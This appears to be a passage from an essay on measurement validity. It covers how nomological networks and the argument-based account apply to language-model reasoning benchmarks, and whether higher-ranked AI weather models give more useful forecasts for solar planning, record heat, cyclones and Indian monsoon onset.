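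Networks explain how two very different procedures can measure the same thing. Physicists measure the sun and a gas in a room in completely different ways, but they call both results temperature because their theory connects both measurements to one quantity. In principle, a test for people and a very different test for language models could measure the same ability for the same reason. But the physicists' theory is well confirmed for the sun and the gas, and a theory of reasoning would have to be equally well confirmed for people and models.

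Cronbach and Meehl also explain why researchers should publish the network. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault, while another includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the first that it doesn't. Neither has made a mistake, and more data of the same sort can't settle their disagreement. Two readers of a reasoning leaderboard can likewise mean different things by "reasoning" without knowing it.

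They described the networks psychologists actually had as crude and half explicit. They wrote that we will know what anxiety is when we know all the laws involving it. They also imagined someone who builds an intelligence test from seven subtests, including vocabulary, arithmetic and reaction time. Four of the seven correlate with one another, and the test's developer decides that intelligence is skill in manipulating words. Then a test in which people arrange blocks, following instructions given in mime, turns out to correlate strongly with the same four, and the developer has to reconsider that definition.

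In that story, the definition changed twice in response to test results. Cronbach and Meehl believed that every result bears on both the theory and the test, so researchers do not establish one before the other. The advice to design the network before the benchmark is therefore more Freiesleben's than theirs. He softens it by including a loop back to the network in his four-step procedure, so the first version can be revised.

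### Step 1: specify the network

Freiesleben's draft for reasoning uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. He says it is widely regarded as the best-supported framework for mental testing. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, or strata.

| Stratum | Freiesleben's term | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| III | General cognitive ability factor | *g*, often interpreted as general intelligence |
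| II | Capabilities | Reasoning, working memory, processing speed, visual processing, long-term retrieval |
| I | Tasks | For reasoning: continuing sequences, solving syllogisms, planning several steps ahead |

A syllogism is a short deductive argument, such as "all whales are mammals, no mammals are fish, so no whales are fish". Whoever specifies the network must say which tasks make up reasoning and how much weight each has, and then how reasoning relates to other capabilities.

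Psychologists use the factor *g* to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but they still argue about whether it is real. Freiesleben doesn't need it to be. Explaining the correlations by a common factor is an optional part of his first step, and he wants only the constraint that capabilities should correlate systematically.

That constraint can be quite demanding. If *g* were the only reason why capabilities $i$ and $j$ correlate, their correlation would be the product of their separate correlations with *g*:

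$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i\,\lambda_j$$

Suppose *g* alone connects reasoning, working memory, retrieval and speed, which correlate with it at .9, .8, .7 and .6. Reasoning then correlates .72 with working memory (.9 × .8), and retrieval correlates .42 with speed (.7 × .6). The product of these two correlations is about .30. The other two ways of pairing the capabilities give .63 × .48 and .54 × .56, which are also about .30. Researchers can test whether the three products are equal without measuring *g*. Unequal products would contradict the idea that *g* alone connects the four capabilities, even if all the scores correlated positively.

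The predictions in Freiesleben's own example are looser. Reasoning should correlate positively with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. Many sets of scores would meet both predictions, so meeting them is weaker evidence than passing the test with the products.

He admits that applying a theory of human cognition to machines involves a non-trivial assumption. He argues that researchers have to start somewhere, that this theory is mature, and that starting from it keeps technical definitions close to what people mean by "reasoning". Researchers would still need data to test whether its relations hold among language models. He also suggests adding relations that researchers extract from language models' representations of words, or learn directly from data. If they learn relations from data, they would need new data to test the network, because a network fitted to a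 set of scores will agree with those scores.

### Step 2: build a benchmark for each task

Researchers who design a single test of reasoning are likely to leave out parts of it, and Freiesleben cites a handbook on intelligence testing that calls the practice "not good". He therefore proposes building tests only for the narrow tasks. In a test of sequence continuation, the model might be given 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and have to answer 21. Its score is its error rate over all such items.

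Each task benchmark then needs its own validation. The items have to be representative, numerous enough and independent of the models, as in Freiesleben and Zezulka's generalization inference. The designers also have to justify their choice of items and their scoring rule. A test of only number sequences, for example, would miss sequences such as Monday, Wednesday, Friday. If two teams independently build good benchmarks for continuing sequences, the scores should correlate strongly. Anyone who wants to use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms has to check that the scores predict success with tax forms.

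Watching how test-takers arrive at their answers is another source of evidence. Cronbach and Meehl mention a US Navy aptitude test that turned out to involve two abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning.

Professional intelligence tests have been through most of these checks, but Freiesleben warns against simply giving them to language models, which may have memorized the answers during training. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with coaching. A test whose scores rise with coaching is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if pupils' intellectual work at school improves too, but a poor one if only the scores rise. Developers who trained a model on thousands of sequence puzzles could make the same comparison by checking whether it also got better at syllogisms and planning, which the training did not cover.

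### Step 3: combine the scores and check the correlations

The reasoning score is a weighted average of the scores on the reasoning tasks, and the weights can determine which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 80 on sequences, 60 on syllogisms and 40 on planning, while model B scores 50, 70 and 70. With weights of .5, .3 and .2, A leads 66 to 60. With equal weights, B leads about 63 to 60. A developer who set the weights after seeing the scores could often decide which model came first, so it helps that the weights are fixed in the network before testing.

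Researchers can compute a weighted average even of scores on unrelated tasks, so Freiesleben adds convergent and discriminant analysis, the two checks that Cronbach and Meehl applied to their imaginary anxiety test. Researchers test many models on every capability in the network and compute the correlations between the capability scores. Reasoning should correlate with capabilities that the theory connects to it, such as working memory (convergent analysis), but not with capabilities that the theory treats as separate (discriminant analysis).

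Cronbach and Meehl use such correlations to put rough limits on how much of a test's reliable variance reflects its construct. Their example is a test of creativity, which they define as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least .40², or 16%, of its reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If it also correlates .60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, they tentatively conclude that at least .60², or 36%, does reflect creativity. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variance.

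The upper limit on the correlation depends on how the capability is defined. If creative people were expected to know more arithmetic, the correlation of .40 would no longer count as a fault. Discriminant analysis is therefore awkward to use with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, because *g* connects all the capabilities and few of them should be uncorrelated with reasoning. Freiesleben gives emotional intelligence as an example of an independent capability, but if it is a mental ability that also depends on *g*, the theory predicts a positive correlation with reasoning, and finding none would count against the network.

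Freiesleben also writes that a single language model with extremely high reasoning and very low working memory would create a mismatch between theory and data. One model is too little evidence for this, because correlations describe groups. Suppose reasoning and working memory correlate at .5 and both follow a bell curve. Among people whose reasoning is two standard deviations above average, about one in a hundred have working memory at least one standard deviation below average. A model with this profile would be unusual but wouldn't contradict the theory. Researchers need scores from many models to show that the relation is missing.

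### Step 4: decide what to blame when a prediction fails

Suppose they test a large number of models and find no correlation between reasoning and working memory. The prediction rested on at least three assumptions. The benchmarks measure what their names say ($T$), the network is right ($N$), and the researchers ran the study properly ($E$). If the three together imply the prediction $P$, then a failed prediction shows only that at least one of them is false:

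$$(T \wedge N \wedge E) \rightarrow P \qquad\text{so}\qquad \neg P \rightarrow (\neg T \vee \neg N \vee \neg E)$$

This is the Duhem–Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same three possibilities. In one of their examples, an inkblot test fails to show the signs that psychoanalysts expected in paranoid patients. The result shows that the link between the test and the theory is unreliable, but not which of the two is at fault.

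Researchers can still make a sensible guess, which will put most of the blame on whatever they trusted less to begin with. Suppose they initially see a 40% chance that the benchmarks are faulty and an independent 20% chance that the network is wrong. They trust the study itself, and they expect the prediction to hold if both are sound and to fail equally often whether the benchmarks, the network or both are at fault. After a failure, the chance that the benchmarks are faulty rises to .40/.52, or 77%, and the chance that the network is wrong rises to .20/.52, or 38%. The two add up to more than 100% because both can be wrong.

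Freiesleben advises language model researchers to doubt the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable where the theory is well supported, as he thinks it is for people, but he also says the theory may not transfer to machines. If researchers start with a 60% chance that the network is wrong for language models, a failure raises that chance to 79%, compared with 53% for the benchmarks, and his advice no longer follows. They would do better to look for separate evidence on each. If three teams independently built tests of working memory, and the scores correlated with one another but not with reasoning, the network would be more likely to be wrong than the benchmarks.

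Changing the network changes what the construct means. Suppose researchers remove the connection between reasoning and working memory, and the revised network then fits the results. They can say that a model reasons in the new sense, but the public will still assume that a good reasoner has a good memory. Each such revision weakens the match with ordinary usage, which was one of Freiesleben's main reasons for starting with a human theory. After enough revisions, it would be more honest to use a different word.

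Cronbach and Meehl set two rules for such cases. Researchers who revise the theory after a failure have to test the new version on fresh data, since otherwise they may only have fitted it to the peculiarities of the old data. People who just want to use a published test should stop using it after a failure. Researchers can take a chance on revising either the test or the theory, but a company choosing a model has no reason to rely on the scores until that work is finished.

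### Can relations give a word its meaning?

Borsboom doubts that psychologists can identify more than a few of their theoretical terms, if any, by relations alone. For example, suppose a network contains only the statements that reasoning and working memory correlate with each other and that both correlate equally with school grades. If someone swaps the two names, every statement is still true, so the relations don't establish which ability is which. Adding tasks to the network solves this particular problem, because syllogisms go with reasoning and repeating a list of digits goes with working memory. But then psychologists are identifying the abilities in large part by the tasks.

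The first of Freiesleben's two replies is that research on language models suggests that people can often characterize words by their relations to other words. This is true, but Borsboom wants to know whether the word "reasoning" refers to anything that a test could measure, which is a different problem. A program that learns from text can capture what "unicorn" means by placing it close to "horse" and "horn", although there are no unicorns.

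Freiesleben's second reply is better. He argues that psychologists' networks are thin partly because it is hard to get the same people to sit dozens of tests, whereas running another benchmark on the same language models is easy. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 recommendation to quantify construct validity with networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Easier testing removes one obstacle, but somebody still has to write and validate a benchmark for every task in the network, and testing models instead of people doesn't make that work easier.

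### Are correlations enough?

Borsboom also argues that even large correlations are not enough to establish validity. Suppose a reasoning benchmark correlates with working memory and not with emotional intelligence, as the network predicts. The benchmark might instead measure how well models handle long questions, which would produce the same correlations because long questions also demand memory.

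Freiesleben replies that if abilities do cause scores, they will also produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition for the network to be right. But, as Cronbach and Meehl point out, two tests of the same construct can correlate weakly if a second attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. For example, a tendency to give long answers might help a model on a test with essay questions and hurt it on a test that accepts only a single number. Even if no ability causes the scores, Freiesleben thinks agreement with the network partly justifies describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology. His answer therefore allows for a benchmark to pass all four steps and still fail Borsboom's definition.

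Researchers who use networks don't have to rely on correlations alone. They could also run an experiment, shortening the questions on the suspicious benchmark without changing the logic to see whether the weaker models catch up. Cronbach and Meehl include experiments among the evidence for construct validity. One of their examples is a maze test designed to measure planning. After brain operations, patients did worse on the maze but not on ordinary verbal tests, which the test's author took as evidence that the maze was the better measure of planning. Freiesleben's procedure checks capability scores only through convergent and discriminant analysis, so Borsboom's objection applies more to that procedure than to the older account behind it.

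### Looking for the causes inside the model

Defenders of the causal account can also try to find the missing causes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the internal components of a model that produce particular behaviour. If they found the components responsible for reasoning, a reasoning benchmark would have something real to measure.

Freiesleben calls the results so far fragmentary. The studies he cites cover narrow topics: facts about places such as Paris (2022), the Golden Gate Bridge (2024) and addition (2025). In the 2025 study, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that language models add numbers using trigonometry. This is a real mechanism, and surprisingly unlike how people add, but addition is only a small part of what anyone means by reasoning. Before changing his mind, Freiesleben would want to see robust connections between internal structures and the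 whole pattern of behaviour associated with a complex capability.

Such a result might be the discovery of a set of components that are active during syllogisms, number sequences and planning. Weakening those components would lower the scores on all three, but leave spelling and recall of facts unchanged. Because this part of Freiesleben's argument depends on how far interpretability research has progressed, a single convincing result of this kind would undo much of it.

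Even then, the result might not establish what the causal account requires, because interpretability researchers usually study what happens inside one model, whereas a leaderboard shows differences between models. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that an ability can cause differences in scores between people without the same causal relation holding within any one person. Similarly, differences in power explain why some cars climb a hill faster than others, although a diesel car and an electric one share no part that could be called "the power".

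Finding a mechanism for reasoning in one model doesn't show that differences in reasoning explain why two models score differently, since one may have had more practice with similar questions. But the causal account also requires less of language models than Freiesleben implies, because a reasoning ability wouldn't have to be the same identifiable part in each of them. Hood (2008), in *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics*, similarly argues that *g* makes sense only as a relation between individuals and doesn't cause anything within them, though statistical models of *g* still limit which theories of individual minds could be true.

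### The theorization inference

Five months after Freiesleben's paper, *Philosophy of Science* accepted the final version of his article with Zezulka, which suggests that the argument-based account can simply absorb networks. Freiesleben and Zezulka take the theorization inference from Kane and propose it for conclusions about hidden abilities. It has two conditions, on top of those for generalization, extrapolation and conceptualization:

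1. There is a theory that explains what the construct is and how it relates to other constructs, together with reasons to think the theory plausible.
2. The evaluation data include samples of the measurable attributes that the theory connects to the construct.

For reasoning, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory could meet the first condition if someone shows why it is plausible for language models. Benchmarks for sequences, syllogisms and planning could meet the second. Freiesleben and Zezulka also want convergent and discriminant analysis before anyone relies on the theory. These requirements are almost the same as those in the four-step procedure.

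They are more flexible about the form of the theory. Besides networks, they mention process theories, which describe the steps by which someone solves a problem, and causal models of the kind Borsboom prefers. A process theory might suit language models, because researchers can inspect a model's intermediate computations in a way they can't with a person's. It might also distinguish two models that get the same scores using different processes, which a network of correlations can't do.

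This answers the objection that the argument-based account can't accommodate the meaning of constructs, but it doesn't fully answer the objection that the account offers little help. The first condition requires a theory to exist, and Freiesleben and Zezulka note that decades of research on human cognition show that such conditions are much easier to state than to meet. A researcher trying to build and revise such a theory will learn more from the four steps.

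### How deep the disagreement goes

The nomological and argument-based accounts mostly disagree about the order of work. Freiesleben calls the difference one of emphasis, and says the network approach should take more from Messick and Kane once researchers have better theories of what language models can do and turn to the legal and ethical consequences of scores. Even Cronbach and Meehl wrote that one validates "only a principle for making inferences" and never the test itself, which is close to Kane's view. In March 2026 Freiesleben counted three accounts of validity. In the article with Zezulka there are only two main positions, and networks have become one kind of theory that an argument can use.

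The order still matters in practice. Researchers who publish a network first commit themselves to predictions that may fail. If they start from a finished benchmark and an attractive claim, they can choose a theory that suits the scores. But a researcher who follows Kane can avoid this by stating the theory before collecting the data, so the risk is no reason to reject his account of validity.

The disagreement with Borsboom is deeper because it is about what "validity" means. If a model's reasoning ability causes its scores but nobody has checked, the test is valid for Borsboom, while for Messick the interpretation has no support yet. If every correlation fits the network, but only because of some quirk in how developers train their models, the interpretation has considerable support even though the test is invalid in Borsboom's sense.

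Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that Borsboom's and Messick's views are potentially complementary. Borsboom says what has to be true of the world for a test to measure something, and Messick provides the methods for finding out whether it is true. Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Hood on this. The distinction is sensible, and it means that most of the disagreement about testing people is about terminology.

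It works less well for language models, at least if Freiesleben is right about them. Hood points out that tests can be valid in Borsboom's sense only if some form of scientific realism is true, so that unobservable attributes like reasoning can really exist. Freiesleben chose networks so that researchers could talk about reasoning in models without committing to realism. If they use the network only to gather evidence for validity in Borsboom's sense, they are again claiming that models have a reasoning ability that causes their scores.

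## Do better forecast scores mean more useful forecasts?

People choosing a weather model can check its forecasts against measurements, but they also need evidence that a better score will lead to better decisions. Meteorologists discussed this problem long before researchers compared machine learning models on WeatherBench. In his 1993 essay *What Is a Good Forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. It has consistency if it matches what the forecaster believes, quality if it matches what happens, and value if it helps people make better decisions.

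Murphy thought that forecasts have no value in themselves and gain it only by influencing decisions. If a farmer will plant on 10 June whatever the forecast, even a perfect forecast is worth nothing to that farmer. Leaderboards rank models by quality, and the decision inference is the step from there to value. Freiesleben and Zezulka take three conditions for it from Kane. They apply to a decision rule, such as "use the model with the lowest error":

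- The rule reflects what the user gains and loses by acting on the forecasts.
- It is fair to the different groups it affects.
- It has no undesirable effects on the wider system, compared with other rules.

### What errors cost a solar planner

Suppose a grid operator uses a forecast of the next day's solar power to decide how much gas-fired backup to book. If the forecast is too high, the operator has to buy emergency power to avoid a blackout, which costs 50 per gigawatt of error. If it is too low, the operator pays for backup it didn't need, which costs 10 per gigawatt. The table shows the errors of two models over six days, with a plus sign for forecasts that were too high.

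| Model | Errors (GW) | Root mean squared error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, −3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | 180 |
| B | +1.5 three times, −1.5 three times | 1.50 | 270 |

Model B would rank higher on a leaderboard, but it costs the operator 50% more than model A. Squaring the errors gives A's two large ones heavy weight, while the operator's costs rise only in proportion to the error. A's errors add up to 6 gigawatts and B's to 9, so a ranking by average absolute error would have put A first.

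The difference between 50 and 10 matters when the operator decides how much solar power to count on. If it commits to $q$ gigawatts and the actual output is $Y$, the expected cost is

$$C(q) = 50\,\mathbb{E}[\max(q-Y,0)] + 10\,\mathbb{E}[\max(Y-q,0)]$$

Let $F(q)$ be the chance that output falls below the commitment $q$. Raising $q$ slightly costs 50 per gigawatt if output falls below $q$ and saves 10 per gigawatt otherwise. The expected cost equals the expected saving when $50F(q) = 10(1-F(q))$, which gives $F(q) = 1/6$. The cheapest commitment is therefore the one-sixth quantile of output.

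Suppose tomorrow's output is equally likely to be 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 gigawatts. A model trained to minimize squared error will forecast the average, 6.5, and an operator who commits to that amount will pay 45 on average. Committing to 4 gigawatts costs only 25 on average. The operator can't work this out from the 6.5 forecast alone, and needs either probabilities or a good record of the model's past errors.

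Such a record can also change which model is more useful. Model B's forecasts were 1.5 gigawatts too high half the time and 1.5 too low the other half. If the operator had subtracted 1.5 from every forecast, it would never have committed too much, and B's cost would have fallen from 270 to 90. No fixed correction would have brought A's cost below 180. B is therefore the better model if the operator corrects the forecasts, though it is worse when they are taken at face value. The correction here benefits from hindsight.

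Probabilistic scores are more closely related to costs. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which WeatherBench 2 uses for ensembles, can be written as

$$\text{CRPS} = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau\,d\tau$$

Here $\rho_\tau$ is the cost to a user who pays $1-\tau$ per unit for overestimates and $\tau$ per unit for underestimates, and who commits to the forecast's $\tau$ quantile. The solar operator's cost has this form with $\tau = 1/6$, apart from a factor of 60. A model with a better CRPS therefore saves users money on average over all values of $\tau$, but it may still be worse for a particular user, such as an operator who depends on the low end of the forecast.

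A ranking holds for every user only under a much stricter condition. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. One source of information is at least as valuable as another for everyone if the second can be produced from the first by leaving out detail or adding noise. For example, anyone can turn "70% chance of rain" into "rain expected", but nobody can recover the 70% from "rain expected" alone. Competing weather models are unlikely to be related in this way, because each will probably get some things right that the other misses. Different users can therefore have good reasons to prefer different models.

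### Record-breaking weather: misses and false alarms

Extreme weather does the most damage but has little effect on a forecast score averaged over a whole year. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether machine learning models also forecast extremes better than physics-based models. They used ERA5 to find the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind at each grid point for each calendar month between 1979 and 2017, then looked for new records in 2018 and 2020. The 2020 data contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from the same events at neighbouring points.

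Over all of 2020, most of the machine learning models predicted temperature better than HRES, ECMWF's single physics-based forecast. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times. The machine learning models underestimated record heat, and they did so by more when the old record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem predicting weather more extreme than any in their training data.

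But testing forecasts only on days when a record was broken creates a problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose the record is 40 °C, and a forecaster knows that tomorrow's high will be either 38 or 42, with equal chance. The best forecast by squared error is 40, which will be two degrees too low whenever the record is broken. A colleague who always forecasts 42 will look perfect on those days, because the test leaves out the false alarms. Underestimates would therefore appear even if the model had no trouble with unfamiliar weather. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also tested cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

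Zhang then worked with Biegert and colleagues on *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), which compared several ways of scoring the same forecasts. The study used forecasts from 708 starting times in 2022, made by HRES and three machine learning models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora. HRES generally came first when the study scored only the records that occurred. With a score that also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three machine learning models at longer lead times.

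That second score isn't neutral either, because it penalizes false alarms more than equally large misses. If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 39 °C on a day that reaches 41 °C gets a penalty of 1, while a forecast of 41 °C on a day that reaches 39 °C gets a penalty of 3. Many people who issue heat warnings would want misses penalized more.

The numbers of misses and false alarms are more useful to them than either ranking. The table gives the figures for heat records, pooled over lead times from one to ten days.

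| Model | Heat records it missed | Its forecast heat records that didn't occur |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% |

For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES missed 47 and gave about 99 false alarms, while Aurora missed 73 and gave about 11. If only misses and false alarms cause harm, HRES is the better choice for anyone to whom a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, and Aurora is better for everyone else. HRES would therefore suit a city where a missed heatwave means deaths and a false alarm means opening cooling centres unnecessarily, while Aurora would suit a company that loses about as much from a miss as from a false alarm.

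This comparison assumes that the forecasts are used without adjustment. A city using Aurora could also issue a warning whenever the forecast temperature is within a degree of the record, which would reduce misses but add false alarms. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather consistently last, and that most of the difference in scores came from poor calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrected each model's forecasts statistically before scoring them and found GraphCast and a Chinese model, FuXi, the most informative in most settings. The correction used the same data as the test, so a user who has to rely on past years would probably gain less from it.

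### Probabilities of record heat

Ensembles avoid much of this trouble because a forecaster can give a record a 30% chance of falling instead of predicting whether it will. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, and two machine learning ensembles, Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational version of the GenCast model. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than ENS, and WeatherGen scored 21% better.

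A forecaster who relied on ENS would also have been surprised by more of the records. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of them were hotter than every forecast in the ENS ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. But most weather services don't issue ECMWF's raw ensemble. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to it, only 9% to 16% of the records were hotter than every forecast, and the ensemble's Brier score for records improved by 14%. A service that already corrects its forecasts would therefore gain less from switching to WeatherNext 2 than the comparison with raw ENS suggests.

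These results use ECMWF's operational analysis as the record of what happened, and developers had fine-tuned both machine learning models on such analyses. When the forecasts were scored against ERA5 instead, their advantage became inconsistent, and ENS had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The two datasets also differ in which records they contain. ERA5 had 622,799 record cases in 2022 and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both.

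Wessel and colleagues therefore also used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 predicted station records better than ENS did, by 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead. WeatherGen's gains over ENS were 7% and 16%. This is some of the best evidence that a higher rank can mean a more useful forecast, since neither model was trained directly on the station data. But the gains were smaller than those measured against the analysis, and about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast from the machine learning ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% that were hotter than every ENS forecast.

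*Beyond the record* tested four machine learning ensembles against ENS on land in 2022, with ERA5 as the reference. At two days ahead, the ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than ENS for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold, on a version of the CRPS that covers only values beyond the old record. For wind, three of the ensembles scored 16% to 19% better than ENS, but a small version of GenCast scored 29% worse. By ten days ahead, the advantage for heat had shrunk to between 2% and 10%.

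The advantage for heat grew to between 55% and 62% for temperatures at least two standard deviations above the old record. The standard deviation here measures how much the local maximum for that calendar month had varied from year to year. Only 28 cases in the data were that extreme, and ENS had predicted such heat about eight times too often. WeatherNext 2 scored 61% better than ENS on the test, but its forecasts for those 28 cases were 18% worse than those of ENS. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, which would benefit a company that loses money on each one but might not benefit an ambulance service. The study warns that a better score than ENS doesn't establish that a forecast is valuable for a particular decision.

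### Tropical cyclones: where and how strong

Emergency planners need to know where a hurricane will come ashore and how strong its winds will be, and one model may not be best at both. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues at the French institute INRIA and the insurer AXA examined the two separately for 178 tropical cyclones. For position, they measured how much probability each ensemble placed around a storm's actual location. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than ENS on about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare, and the operational version of GenCast did better on 78%. An earlier version of GenCast did better than ENS on 68% of 106 storms from 2021 to 2023.

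Both newer models tended to underestimate the storms' strongest winds, while ENS stayed within 10% of the reference on average. FGN was better at predicting where in the storm the strongest winds would be, but not how strong they would be. Someone deciding which stretch of coast to evacuate has good reason to prefer the model with the better location scores. An insurer estimating damage, or an engineer deciding whether a crane can stay up, can't rely on a ranking by location scores, because damage rises steeply with wind speed.

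The choice of storms also limits what the study can show about warnings. The researchers started each forecast 12 hours before the first recorded wind observation of a storm they already knew had become a hurricane or typhoon. A hurricane centre has to deal with false alarms all season, but the researchers did not test how often the models predict cyclones that never form, as Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge.

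### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Farmers in much of India depend on a single rainy season of about four months. If they plant after a few early showers and a long dry spell follows, the crop may fail. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) therefore tested forecasts of the date on which continuous rain begins locally. They checked the forecasts against rain gauges instead of ERA5, whose rainfall data are unreliable. They measured the error in days, missed onsets, and false alarms that could lead farmers to plant too early. Their baseline was the average onset date in past years, which many farmers know.

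They evaluated six machine learning models and ECMWF's physics-based model on the seasons from 2019 to 2024. In the central monsoon region, most of the models were about two days more accurate than the average onset date when forecasting up to 15 days ahead. At 16 to 30 days, most did about as well as the average date or worse. No model came first on every measure and in every region, and six seasons with one onset each were too few for a firm ranking.

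GraphCast was the only model whose average error and false alarm rate were worse than the baseline's in every period the researchers tested. The same model beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 targets in the comparison that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite. The two results are compatible, because those targets were forecasts of up to ten days and nobody had optimized the model to predict the start of the monsoon weeks ahead. But an official who had chosen GraphCast because of that comparison would have sent farmers worse information than they already had.

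Aitken and colleagues argue that even the average date is too weak a baseline. On 26 June, a farmer who is still waiting for the rain knows that it hasn't started. For an area around 18 degrees north, past dates give a 9% chance that onset falls in the following week. That figure includes all the years in which the rain had already come by then. If it comes later than 26 June in about 21% of years, then the chance for a farmer who is still waiting is

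$$\frac{0.09}{0.21} \approx 0.43$$

or about the 42% that the researchers' model gives. Against this baseline, the machine learning models alone no longer offered a reliable improvement at longer lead times. The researchers combined two of them with the updated historical probabilities, giving the models more weight for the coming week and history more weight further ahead. The combination beat the updated baseline by about 15% on the Brier score one week ahead and remained slightly better at four weeks.

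In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts from the combined system to 38 million farmers. The rains reached southern India very early that year and then stopped moving north for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted this unusual pause, and their Brier score was about 20% better than that of the historical averages. One season is not much evidence, but nobody could have tuned the system to it in advance.

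The messages gave probabilities for the same reason the solar operator needed them. If there is a 30% chance of a false start to the rains, a family with no savings may find planting too risky, while a neighbouring family with a salaried earner may plant anyway. The forecaster doesn't know each family's circumstances, so a single instruction to plant or wait would be wrong for one of them.

Aitken and colleagues recommend judging a forecast's value by whether farmers change their decisions, as Murphy's definition suggests, and not by whether they harvest more that year. Suppose a forecast of a likely dry spell leads a farmer to buy drought-tolerant seed with a lower average yield. If the rain then arrives on time, the harvest will be smaller than with the usual seed, although the purchase was sensible insurance. This is a good argument against judging forecasts by one harvest. But farmers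 may also change their plans because of a bad forecast that they trust, so the test works only if they understand the forecast and its probabilities are accurate. Scores are still needed to check whether the probabilities are accurate.

### Who gets the better forecasts

To apply the fairness condition, people first have to decide what should be equal. *SAFE* (2025) compared several machine learning models' errors by country income, for forecasts of temperature and the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level. At 12 hours ahead, four of the models had their largest errors in low-income countries. By 48 hours, every model's errors were larger in richer countries, and the gap grew with lead time.

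The review *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) cites a comparison with nearly the opposite result. ECMWF's machine learning model, AIFS, improved on HRES overall, but wealthier and more densely populated regions gained more. Both findings can be true. Suppose a new model reduces the typical error from 2.0 to 1.7 degrees in a rich country and from 1.00 to 0.95 in a poor one. The rich country gains more but still has the larger error. Many rich countries lie at latitudes where the weather changes a lot from day to day, which makes large errors more likely. In much of the tropics, temperature varies less, so a forecast can have a small error and still add little to what people already know.

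Forecasts are often much less accurate in poorer countries. Masiwal and colleagues note that one-day forecasts in some low-income countries are worse than seven-day forecasts in high-income ones. For record heat, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 31% to 32% better than that of ENS in Asia, with the smallest improvements in Africa and the temperate parts of the southern hemisphere. The statistical correction of ENS improved the score in Africa by only 2% to 3%. These differences don't show up in a global average, so a weather service in Nairobi should check the results for its own region before it adopts the model with the best overall score.

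Even the same improvement in accuracy could matter more to some people than to others, since a false alarm does more harm to a farmer without savings. But machine learning models are cheap to run, and several are open to everyone, so a weather service that could never afford a supercomputer can now produce its own ensemble and test it against its own rain gauges. Accuracy scores don't measure that benefit, though it may improve fairness more than reducing error by a few per cent would.

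### Effects on the wider system

Kane's third condition concerns the effects of many people following the same rule. If every grid operator in a region chooses the model at the top of the leaderboard, they will tend to be short of power on the same days. Suppose ten operators each have a typical error of 1 gigawatt. Their typical combined error is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 gigawatts, if their errors are independent, but 10 gigawatts if they all make the same error. In that case, neighbours have no spare power to sell one another.

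In practice, operators' errors are never fully independent, because the operators share the same weather. Using different machine learning models may not make the errors much more independent, since Zhang and colleagues found that such models tend to fail on the same record-breaking events, perhaps because they share training data. Operators would get more protection by keeping a physics-based forecast alongside the machine learning ones, even if it ranks lower.

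Most machine learning weather models need a physics-based system to supply the starting state for each forecast. If weather services cut spending on physics-based systems because those systems rank lower on leaderboards, the machine learning forecasts could get worse. Researchers have begun to build models that work directly from observations, which would reduce this dependence.

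## Do networks of human abilities hold for language models?

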